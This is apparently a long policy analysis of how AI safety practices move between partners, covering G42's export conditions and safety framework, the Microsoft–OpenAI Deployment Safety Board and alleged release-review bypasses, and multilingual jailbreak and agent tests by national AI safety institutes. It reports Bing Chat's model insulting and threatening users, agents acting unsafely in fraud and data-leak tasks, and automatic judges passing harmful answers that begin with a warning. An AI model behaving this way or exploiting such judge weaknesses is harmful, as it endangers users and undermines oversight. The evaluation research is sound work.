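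Nobody outside the government seems sure what becoming a US company means. The export law specialists consulted for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a clause. It might require G42 only to incorporate in an American state, or it might require G42 to sell a majority of its shares to American investors. In November 2026 G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial ties to the US and would comply with all applicable requirements, but it declined to comment further. If American investors took control, they could give G42's managers orders, and the contract with Microsoft would matter less.

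The department tightened other rules on 19 November 2026. Chips for the UAE still need a licence unless everyone receiving them is on the approved list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre anywhere in the world now needs authorisation to get advanced chips if it provides Chinese companies with computing power above a set limit, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre will not supply it, the department presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner starts using them in this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The US government therefore keeps some power over a data centre after the chips arrive.

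Microsoft put customer checks into its contract with G42 in 2024, when US regulators had only proposed a similar rule. Export law now requires the checks too, so it will be hard to tell whether G42 does them because of Microsoft or the Commerce Department. No US regulation restricted the export of AI models in May 2024. The Biden administration introduced a control on model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it, and the November rule removed it. If Microsoft does send weights to Abu Dhabi, its contract may be the main legal protection for them.

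All of the published conditions concern who gets the chips and how they use them. They give G42 a strong motive to keep chips and computing power away from Chinese companies, but almost none to find out whether its own models are dangerous. Politics has weakened even the first motive. Hindustan Times reported that the UAE gained better access in July after it carried out airstrikes against Iran alongside the US, and the Commerce Department cited the UAE's part in that war when it changed the rule. If a government hands out chips for help in a war, a company has less reason to think that its compliance record will decide its access. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reported a more favourable view from Core42.

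### What G42 did after signing

In May 2024, a month after the Microsoft deal, G42 signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at the AI summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to define the level of risk that would be intolerable without further safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments are voluntary, and no tribunal can penalise a company for breaking them.

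In September 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced two centres in Abu Dhabi. One, which they would found and fund together, was to develop and share good practice in responsible AI across the Middle East and the Global South. The other was a branch of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, which works on food security, climate and language models for neglected languages. Only the first has much to do with safety practices. In February 2025 the two companies and a local AI university set up the Responsible AI Future Foundation. Its purpose is so similar to the first centre's that it may be the same project under another name.

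G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in the same month. The framework sets capability thresholds for help with making biological weapons and for automated cyberattacks. G42 may later add thresholds for models that operate autonomously or manipulate people. The company promises to evaluate its models throughout their life. Riskier models get stronger safeguards, which are graded on two separate scales.

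| Level | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against theft of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | Few needed; G42 might release the model openly |
| 2 | Live monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of odd behaviour | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red-teaming, release in phases, adversarial testing | Encryption, access shared among several parties, "zero-trust" systems that verify every request |
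| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

If an evaluation showed that a new model could give serious help with a biological weapon, G42 might put it on level 3 of both scales. Staff would then have to *red-team* the model (have people attack it to find its weaknesses) and limit its first release to a few users. No single employee should be able to copy the weights.

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework, compliance and incident response. G42 promises regular checks on whether its staff follow the rules, though it does not name an outside auditor on its summary page. It also promises to publish a transparency report every year.

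G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. It allowed six months to set up the board, put basic security in place and define dangerous capabilities. It would expand red-teaming and monitoring over the next six months, then move on to continuous improvement and work with outside bodies. If the first phase began when the framework was published, G42 has been in the last phase since February 2026. That month it also signed an agreement with Credo AI, an American company that sells software for managing AI risks.

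### Was it Microsoft's doing?

In September 2024, Microsoft and G42 gave their contract some credit for changing G42's practices. They wrote that G42 was adopting Microsoft's responsible AI policies "in connection with our partnership" and with commitments to the US and UAE governments. The policies govern the design and use of AI applications, require security plans for training and deploying models, and set up red-teaming. This is the most direct evidence that a practice passed from Microsoft to G42. But it comes from the two parties with the most to gain from the claim, and they cite the government commitments as a second cause.

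A more obvious explanation for G42's frontier framework is that the company had promised one in Seoul, and it published the framework in the month of the deadline. Microsoft published its own that same month, February 2025. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, also published frameworks after Seoul without an agreement like G42's, so a company did not need such a contract to produce one.

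Some companies, however, broke the promise they made in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published a framework, and two of them are useful to compare with G42. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi, faces much the same government as G42 but has no assurance agreement with Microsoft. Mistral AI is a French developer in which Microsoft took a small stake in 2024, also without a known agreement of this kind. Two cases can't settle the question, and both organisations differ from G42 in many other ways. But they suggest that signing in Seoul was not always enough, and that the contract, or the hope of getting chips, may have made G42 more likely to keep its word.

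The text of the framework is a better guide to who taught G42 what to write. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of the elements that such frameworks have in common:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards at deployment
- conditions for halting deployment or development
- thorough evaluations at set times
- accountability
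- a way to update the policy

G42's summary covers most of the list but gives no conditions for halting, which are the commitments most likely to cost the company money. Any such conditions would be in the full document. Microsoft's framework also shares most of these elements, but so do the frameworks of companies with no ties to Microsoft, so the overlap is not evidence of copying.

The two frameworks differ in their less common features. Microsoft rates the risk from each capability it tracks as low, medium, high or critical, and it tracks advanced autonomy, which G42 has left for later. G42 has separate numbered scales for deployment and security, which have no close match in Microsoft's framework. They look more like the scales in Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework, which also had numbered levels for each. If G42 borrowed its structure from another developer, Microsoft is not the most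 likely source.

G42 says it built the framework with METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. METR had studied other companies' frameworks, so its advice could easily explain why G42's contains the usual elements.

### How the two frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and a vague phrase such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: *identification* (how a company finds risks), *analysis* (how it decides which risks are too great), *treatment* (what it does about them), and *governance* (who decides and who checks).

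| | G42 | Microsoft | Naver | Cohere | Median of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 17% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 16% |
| Analysis | 18% | 13% | 7% | 5% | 17% |
| Treatment | 24% | 28% | 8% | 12% | 21% |
| Governance | 38% | 25% | 18% | 7% | 20% |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 10% | 8% | 18% |

G42 came third of the twelve, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and ahead of Microsoft. It was one of only three companies that scored above 10% for explaining why they excluded some kinds of risk. A licensee or junior partner that just copied its senior partner's policy would be unlikely to score higher than the original, so the result supports the view that G42 also learned from other advisers. However, Microsoft scored higher on treatment, which includes the safeguards themselves, and more than half of G42's overall lead over Microsoft comes from governance.

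However, all the authors did the work at SaferAI, which had helped to write G42's framework, as they disclose in the study. The criteria build on a scheme that SaferAI staff had helped to devise, so a company that took SaferAI's advice would tend to cover what SaferAI looks for. I would therefore put little weight on the six-point gap between G42 and Microsoft. The gap between G42 and Naver or Cohere is larger, but SaferAI's help could account for part of that too.

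### Evidence that the framework changes decisions

Stelling and colleagues rated only the text of G42's framework, so a high score would not show that G42 follows it. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model and its test results) although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. For G42, adoption in practice would mean an audit that led it to fix faults, an evaluation with published results, or a release that the governance board delayed.

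Microsoft says the companies have built "a strong compliance infrastructure", based on auditing standards, to carry out the assurance agreement. In 2024, G42 said its compliance programme was designed to be "best in class" and that it and its affiliates did no business with anyone on the US government's main list of restricted parties. Turning away customers costs money, so this last policy would be real adoption if G42 keeps to it. Microsoft and the Commerce Department can also check this kind of practice. In these accounts, neither company names a model that G42 held back, restricted or retested for safety reasons.

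The US government's repeated approvals are weak evidence that G42 protects its chips properly. Officials had information that the public lacks, and they probably would not have extended G42's access if they had caught it passing chips to China. But they had diplomatic reasons to be generous, and nothing they have published suggests that they looked at how G42 tests its models.

A framework like this also has very little effect on a company's releases until one of its models comes close to a threshold. If all of G42's models are well below the thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, its board could follow every rule and never have to delay a release. Outsiders could still check whether the company had run the evaluations showing that its models were below the thresholds. The promised transparency reports are the natural place for that information, and because they are meant to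 be annual, the first would have been due by February 2026. A report that named the models, gave their test results and identified who checked them would be much better evidence than the framework itself.

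## What happens when two partners share the decision to release a model?

A company can sign a strict safety contract and still decide alone when to release a model. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI tried to share that decision by setting up the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that reviews powerful models before release. Both companies are American, but theirs is the best-documented joint review between a licensor and its licensee, and the release that caused the main dispute took place in India.

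### How the board reviews a model

The main account of the board is Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, which the company wrote in October 2023 after the British government asked AI developers about their safety policies. No law or public commitment required the two companies to review a model before releasing it when they set up the board. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go to the board before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a product. Microsoft did not say what the thresholds were.

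Staff from the companies prepare detailed documents for each review, recording what risks they looked for, how they measured them and what they did to reduce them. The work can include red-teaming and bringing in outside testers. The review also covers what Microsoft calls capability discovery, or finding out what the model can do. The staff follow Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook, and draw on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models.

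Microsoft then does a second review on its own. Before releasing a product, it tests the safeguards that the bare model lacks, such as filters that block harmful answers. For Bing Chat, the chatbot it added to its search engine in February 2023, Microsoft first red-teamed the underlying model with OpenAI, and then its own experts red-teamed the chatbot.

Joint reviews like these ought to spread judgement as well as documents, because staff from the two companies have to agree on what a test result means. It is harder to say what either company learned. Microsoft had run an AI red team since 2018, a year before the partnership began, so it did not get the idea of red-teaming from OpenAI.

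Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Its description does not cover who sits on the board, what happens if the two sides disagree, or what either company can do if the other releases a model without approval. It gives no example of a release that the board delayed. It also does not say when the board reviewed GPT-4, and that date would help settle what happened in India.

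### The test in India

On 23 November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's public help forum that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" was rude, and that their conversation had descended into insults and threats on both sides. Few people noticed the post until February 2023, when Microsoft launched Bing Chat and new users saw the same behaviour in long conversations. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* then reported that Microsoft had already tested the chatbot on the public in India.

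The forum post is good evidence of a public test about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It can't show which model the chatbot used or whether the Deployment Safety Board had approved the test.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker in April 2026 and based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, that OpenAI had advised against the test, and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, heard about it informally after a meeting of the company's directors in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

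It is less clear who knew about the test, and when. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time, but OpenAI had advised against the test, so someone there presumably knew it was planned. Perhaps OpenAI's safety staff knew of the plan and objected, while its executives or directors did not know that Microsoft had gone ahead. If so, the objection never reached anyone senior enough to make Microsoft heed it.

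The test came up again in May 2026, at the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. She testified that the company had become less interested in research and more in products. As an example, she cited Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), a short summary in the e-commerce news digest Shopifreaks. A longer report on that day's testimony in Piedmont Exedra, a Californian local news site, does not mention India. Campbell was under oath and had been working at OpenAI when the test took place, but neither report makes clear whether she knew about it first-hand.

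The court also watched recorded testimony from McCauley that day. She described a chief executive who resisted oversight, and said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. This fits The New Yorker's account, since a director who learned of such a test by chance might well have had doubts. But Piedmont Exedra reports nothing from her about India, so her testimony supports that account only indirectly.

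The test is well established, and so is the use of GPT-4, which Microsoft eventually confirmed. The claim that Microsoft lacked the board's clearance is probably true, but it depends on The New Yorker's sources and a brief report of Campbell's evidence. The claim doesn't contradict what Microsoft told the British government, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the test and before the official release. Microsoft's account of how it prepared Bing Chat covers the red-teaming before the February preview but leaves out the test in India.

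### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Another alleged bypass came up at the trial, and it is easy to confuse with the first because both involve a version of GPT-4. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

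Dupré does not name the model, but it was probably GPT-4 Turbo. The next day, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 announced in November 2023, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on charity governance, about this, and Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct. Schizer assumed the allegation was true, so his answer is not evidence for it. Murati's testimony is evidence that Altman made a false statement, but it doesn't establish that the model was released without a safety review.

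| | Test in India | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2022 | Announced November 2023 |
| Who allegedly bypassed the review | Microsoft, the licensee | OpenAI, the developer |
| Best evidence | Microsoft's confirmation that it used GPT-4, and Campbell's testimony that the board had not yet evaluated it | Murati's testimony that Altman misinformed her about the lawyers' view |
| Still unclear | When the board reviewed GPT-4 | Whether the model had a review in the end |

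If both allegations are true, each partner tried to avoid the review within about a year. Microsoft could bypass the board because it had a working copy of GPT-4, and Altman allegedly misinformed a colleague about what the lawyers had decided.

### What the companies replied

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that the test in India had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that it had. Madhyamam does not report any explanation from Microsoft for going ahead with the test.

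At the trial, OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft all denied Musk's allegations. They argued that he was suing to help his own AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Altman defended his record when he testified on 12 May (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Microsoft's lawyers reminded the jury that much of the quarrel predated the company's involvement, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). These responses address the lawsuit as a whole and don't settle the question of the board's clearance.

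Murati's other testimony was more favorable to Altman. She said her complaint about him concerned the chaos he caused rather than safety, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She also wanted him to stay as chief executive when the directors dismissed him in November 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her mixed loyalties make her easier to believe on the specific point about the lawyers.

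Musk was asking for $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. He claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich its insiders and Microsoft. The two sides made closing arguments in mid-May. Neither verdict could settle the dispute about India, because the jury did not have to decide whether Microsoft had followed the board's procedures.

### Why a joint board can fail

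OpenAI was developing its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft needed a working copy of GPT-4 to run it in Bing. Microsoft could therefore start a test without the board's approval, which a licensee without its own copy could not have done.

Suppose two companies each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve the release, there is a 4% chance that the model is released (0.2 × 0.2). If either can release it alone, the model is withheld only when both recognize the danger, which has a 64% chance of happening (0.8 × 0.8). The chance of release is then 36%, higher than the 20% chance with a single owner.

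The Deployment Safety Board was presumably meant to work in the first way. But when both companies hold the model and nothing physically prevents a release, the risk is closer to that of the second. Real mistakes are also not independent. The two companies shared test results and both wanted to launch, so if one missed a danger, the other was more likely to miss it too. A joint review would therefore cut the risk by less than calculated.

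Microsoft also had its own reasons to hurry. According to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the partnership had always had commercial goals, including cloud business and the use of OpenAI's technology in Microsoft's products. In late 2022 Microsoft was preparing a chatbot that might win users from Google. Microsoft would have lost some of that advantage if it had delayed, while OpenAI would have shared the embarrassment if the model had behaved badly. A company in that position tends to value a review less than the two partners together should.

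OpenAI had little leverage over Microsoft. It could complain, withhold later models or go to court, but it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, shortly after the test. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI let the matter drop because of that money, though the timing gave it a reason to avoid a dispute. Microsoft's description of the board includes nothing like the penalties and arbitration in its later contract with G42.

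Microsoft's managers may also have believed that they did not need approval. The board reviews models before their "first release", and a product team could regard a small trial in one country as preparation for a release. Microsoft lists gradual release among its safeguards for Bing Chat, because it can reveal problems before most users have the product. The weakness of this defence is that the people in India were members of the public, who would have been exposed to any danger from the model before the board had reviewed it.

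The board may still have improved other releases that nobody had reason to leak or testify about. And Campbell could describe the India test as a breach, rather than an ordinary product trial, only because the companies had agreed on a procedure in advance.

### What would have changed the result

A clearer definition would have been the easiest fix. The companies could have agreed that a model needs approval before anyone outside the two firms uses it, even in a small trial, and in any country. If Microsoft's managers had misunderstood the rule, that change alone might have been enough.

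If Microsoft's staff understood the joint approval rule and ignored it, a technical barrier would have worked better. Microsoft could have set up its release system so that a new OpenAI model could not reach the public until one named person at each company had approved it. Because Microsoft ran the system, its engineers could still have overridden the barrier, but they would have had to do so deliberately, and the override would have left a record.

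The companies could also have agreed beforehand on a consequence for any unapproved release, such as a three-month wait for the next model. OpenAI would then not have had to choose between ignoring the breach and starting a quarrel with its main investor. The delay would have had to apply automatically, because otherwise OpenAI would have been tempted to waive it whenever it needed something from Microsoft.

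Finally, the joint board could have reported every review and breach to the directors of both companies. McCauley would then have learned of the test from a report rather than a chance conversation. The report would have come too late to stop the test, but the directors could have demanded changes before Bing Chat reached many more people in February.

Even a proper review might have let the test go ahead. The chatbot misbehaved mainly in long conversations with real people, which a laboratory test can easily miss. But the board could have attached conditions, such as a limit on the length of conversations and a duty to read users' complaints. Microsoft imposed a limit of five exchanges in February 2023, after the same problem became a public embarrassment. It could have done so three months earlier if someone had acted on the forum post.

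### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

The two companies have rewritten their partnership twice since the disputed releases. Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. Those rights now include models built after OpenAI reaches *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a system that can do most valuable work as well as people. An independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

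Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models come "with appropriate safety guardrails". This is the most direct reference to safety in the licence terms, but it does not specify what the guardrails are or who decides whether they are appropriate. If Microsoft decides alone, the clause adds little to its existing reviews. If OpenAI or an outside body can withhold a model until the guardrails are ready, the clause would be a stronger safeguard than a review Microsoft can bypass.

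Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure partnership with new governance framework* explains that this category covers models meant only for research or internal use, but excludes model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, to which Microsoft retains separate rights. Microsoft may therefore lose access to OpenAI's methods while it still has the models. That would be bad for safety, since a licensee needs to know how its partner built a model to judge where it might fail.

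In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's products will still appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the capabilities they need. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a total cap and regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

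The April terms make OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, so OpenAI may be more willing to object to a breach. But they also weaken joint review. When Microsoft had exclusive rights, its objection could have held back much of a model's distribution. If OpenAI can sell the same model through a rival cloud, Microsoft may achieve nothing by objecting except losing customers. The rival would have no seat on a board that Microsoft and OpenAI set up for themselves, so each new distributor would need its own review agreement.

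### Has the board lasted?

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still reviews models. In October 2023 Microsoft wrote about it as an active body and expected its procedures to evolve. The April 2026 announcement covers the licence, the cloud arrangements and the payments between the companies, but does not mention the board. That isn't evidence that they closed it, because the announcement is a short summary of commercial terms and the board's procedures may belong to a separate agreement. However, the companies have publicly given the licence an end date, and the announcement contains no similar promise about joint review.

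Several people who knew the earlier reviews have left. Murati now runs another AI company, and McCauley resigned as a director in November 2023. Campbell left OpenAI after learning that it would dissolve her team, which worked on AGI risks. New staff can follow a written review procedure, but they may not know which past releases went wrong or how colleagues got around the rules.

In September 2026 Microsoft began offering GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, through its Foundry service for software developers (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*). The simplest evidence that the board still exists would be a dated record showing that it finished reviewing Astra before the first outside customer used the model.

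## How do evaluation methods move between partners?

An evaluation should be easier to share than most safety practices because its tasks, code and scoring rule are all files. A partner abroad could have a first score the same day it receives them. A release decision is much harder to copy because it depends on the people making it.

A partner that receives the files for an evaluation gets less than it may expect. The tasks target particular misuses, so a test of American tax fraud will miss frauds that are common in Nairobi. The files include one way of prompting the model, but the partner still needs the skill to find a better one when a capable model does badly. The scoring rule covers clear answers, but whoever reads the borderline ones has to judge them. If the partner's users speak another language, someone also has to translate everything.

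The best evidence on these problems comes from governments. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models, and in May 2024 they launched an international network. Its members ran three joint tests over the next fourteen months and published what went wrong. The institutes had less reason than commercial partners to hide their methods from each other, so companies may well find sharing harder.

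| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia; UK for cyber tasks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for cyber tasks |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each half |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, cyberattacks | Fraud, leaks of private data, cyberattacks |
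| Languages | Up to 14 | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Software | Moonshot and Inspect | Moonshot; Inspect for cyber tasks | Moonshot; Inspect for cyber tasks |

Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore, are free programs that run a set of tests on a model and record its answers. Teams that use the same program can run each other's tests without rebuilding them.

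### One test, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same school maths problems. All three showed it eight worked examples first, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the model scored 96.4% in the US, 94.8% in the UK and 89.9% in Singapore.

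The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long an answer it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Working alone, the Singaporean team would have reported that the model got one problem in ten wrong instead of about one in 26. It learned of the fault because two other teams had run the same test and got different results.

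Debugging could not remove the differences between the teams' scores on a second test, which measured reading comprehension. The American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3, on a scale that combines the share of correct answers the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 80 on this scale, the model would have crossed it in the American team's test but not in the other two.

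A partner could copy the American prompt and probably get the American score for that model. But the next model may need a different prompt, and then the partner needs someone who can write one. The tests were also easy and public, and the institutes chose them to practise working together. I expect prompting skill to matter more on a hard test, such as one for hacking, where a model can fail in many more ways.

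### What translation changes

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and sent the answers to native speakers at the other institutes with a grading guide. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models mostly did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably.

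English was not the safest language on privacy, where it scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. A developer therefore can't assume that its safeguards work best in its home language.

A test can become invalid even when it is translated accurately. Canada's team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt involved copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the request was no longer a problem. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which those cultures consider impolite. A scoring script that looks for "I cannot help with that" could easily miss a polite refusal.

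The institutes changed how they worked within three months of learning from the first exercise, a small example of adoption. For the cyber tasks, they agreed on all the prompts in advance and let the UK run everything in Inspect, which saved time afterwards, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### The automatic judge

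People take a long time to read thousands of answers, so testers often have another language model grade them. This automatic judge is easy to send abroad because it is only a model and a set of instructions. When the institutes compared one with their human reviewers, the two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages they disagreed on 5% or less.

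The judge's most common mistake was to accept a harmful answer because it began with a warning. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man would work for a DNA test. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge passed this answer as factual and suitably cautious, while the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead. Human review was not fully reliable either, because some reviewers changed their minds when they reread an answer, and most languages had few reviewers to check each other.

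A judge can also have a low disagreement rate and still miss many unsafe answers. Suppose a developer sends its judge to a partner, which gives a model 1,000 harmful requests in the partner's language. The model gives unsafe answers to 50 of them. The judge catches 60% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, so it misses 20 of the 50 unsafe answers but is wrong about only 39 of the 1,000 answers overall.

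| | Unsafe answers | Safe answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Judge passes | 20 | 931 | 951 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 49 of the 1,000 answers as unsafe, and the true number is 50. The totals nearly match only because its 19 false alarms almost offset the 20 unsafe answers it missed. It disagrees with a human on 39 answers, or 3.9%, which is a lower rate than the real judge's in six of the ten languages. But unsafe answers are so rare here that a judge that passed every answer would disagree with the human only 5% of the time.

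A partner with a small budget might have someone reread only the flagged answers. That person would remove the 19 false alarms and report 30 unsafe answers, which is further from the true total of 50 than the judge's count of 49. Finding the 20 that the judge missed requires reading answers it passed. A random sample of 100 of those would contain about two unsafe answers on average, with roughly an 11% chance of containing none.

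The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, cites the institutes' results, including the large gaps in Japanese and Telugu, in its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). A finding from public bodies has thus reached the developers' own guidance, though the citation alone does not show that developers have changed how they test their models.

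### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents working with tools such as e-mail or a file search. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that the two models tested for fraud and leaks behaved safely in only about 46% and 23% of tasks. The institutes used two automatic judges this time, and kept the judges' verdicts off the human reviewers' sheet to avoid influencing the reviewers. One judge disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the reviewers. A partner therefore can't work out a correction for a judge in one language and apply it in another.

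Translators could also make more mistakes when the tests involved agents. If the task uses a Farsi name for a person and the tool still has the English one, the agent will fail for a reason unrelated to safety. For about 130 tools per language, teams had to decide which parts of the code a local programmer would write in the local language.

The Farsi results show why someone has to interpret the scores. On leaks of sensitive information, one model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that reviewed the answers suspected that the model was simply worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A partner that received only the scores would probably have taken them as good news for Farsi speakers.

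Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks of its own, including phishing and impersonation, and the other institutes translated and used them. So methods can also move from a newer institute to older ones, which seems the most direct way to deal with a list of threats written elsewhere.

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the EU's role. One of their two test sets was Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, in a version built by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US was not among the listed participants, so the exercise apparently used CAISI's code without its staff taking part.

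The shared files also contained faults. In a puzzle from the other test set, Intercode, the instructions told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of that. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Seah and colleagues point out that a better model could have worked around most of these faults. Still, a tester who didn't read the transcripts would have attributed all the failures to the model.

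Written lessons can also contain errors. In one document, the detailed results show that raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurts Model E and hardly affects Model F. The summary of key findings reverses the two models, so a partner who read only the summary would adjust the wrong one.

### Writing the lessons down

The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. In 2026 it completed its first guidance on good practice, written mainly for outside evaluators. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a test, which settings to hold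 constant, how to get the best performance out of a model, and how to keep logs and find bugs. Members also considered which details are too sensitive to share.

Much of this was once tacit knowledge. A new team can now read that it should check how its software extracts answers, which the Singaporeans needed help to discover. It will still need practice to recognise when a model has failed because of a poor prompt. The members also have somewhat different aims. CAISI published its own draft practices, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

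Before the network first met, *Safer together* suggested that its members might eventually recognise each other's evaluations, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in every country. The 2024 scores show the risk, because an institute that had accepted Singapore's first maths result would have accepted a score affected by a bug. Recognition seems safer if the receiving institute gets the transcripts and settings and reruns a sample itself.

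### Singapore's work with developers

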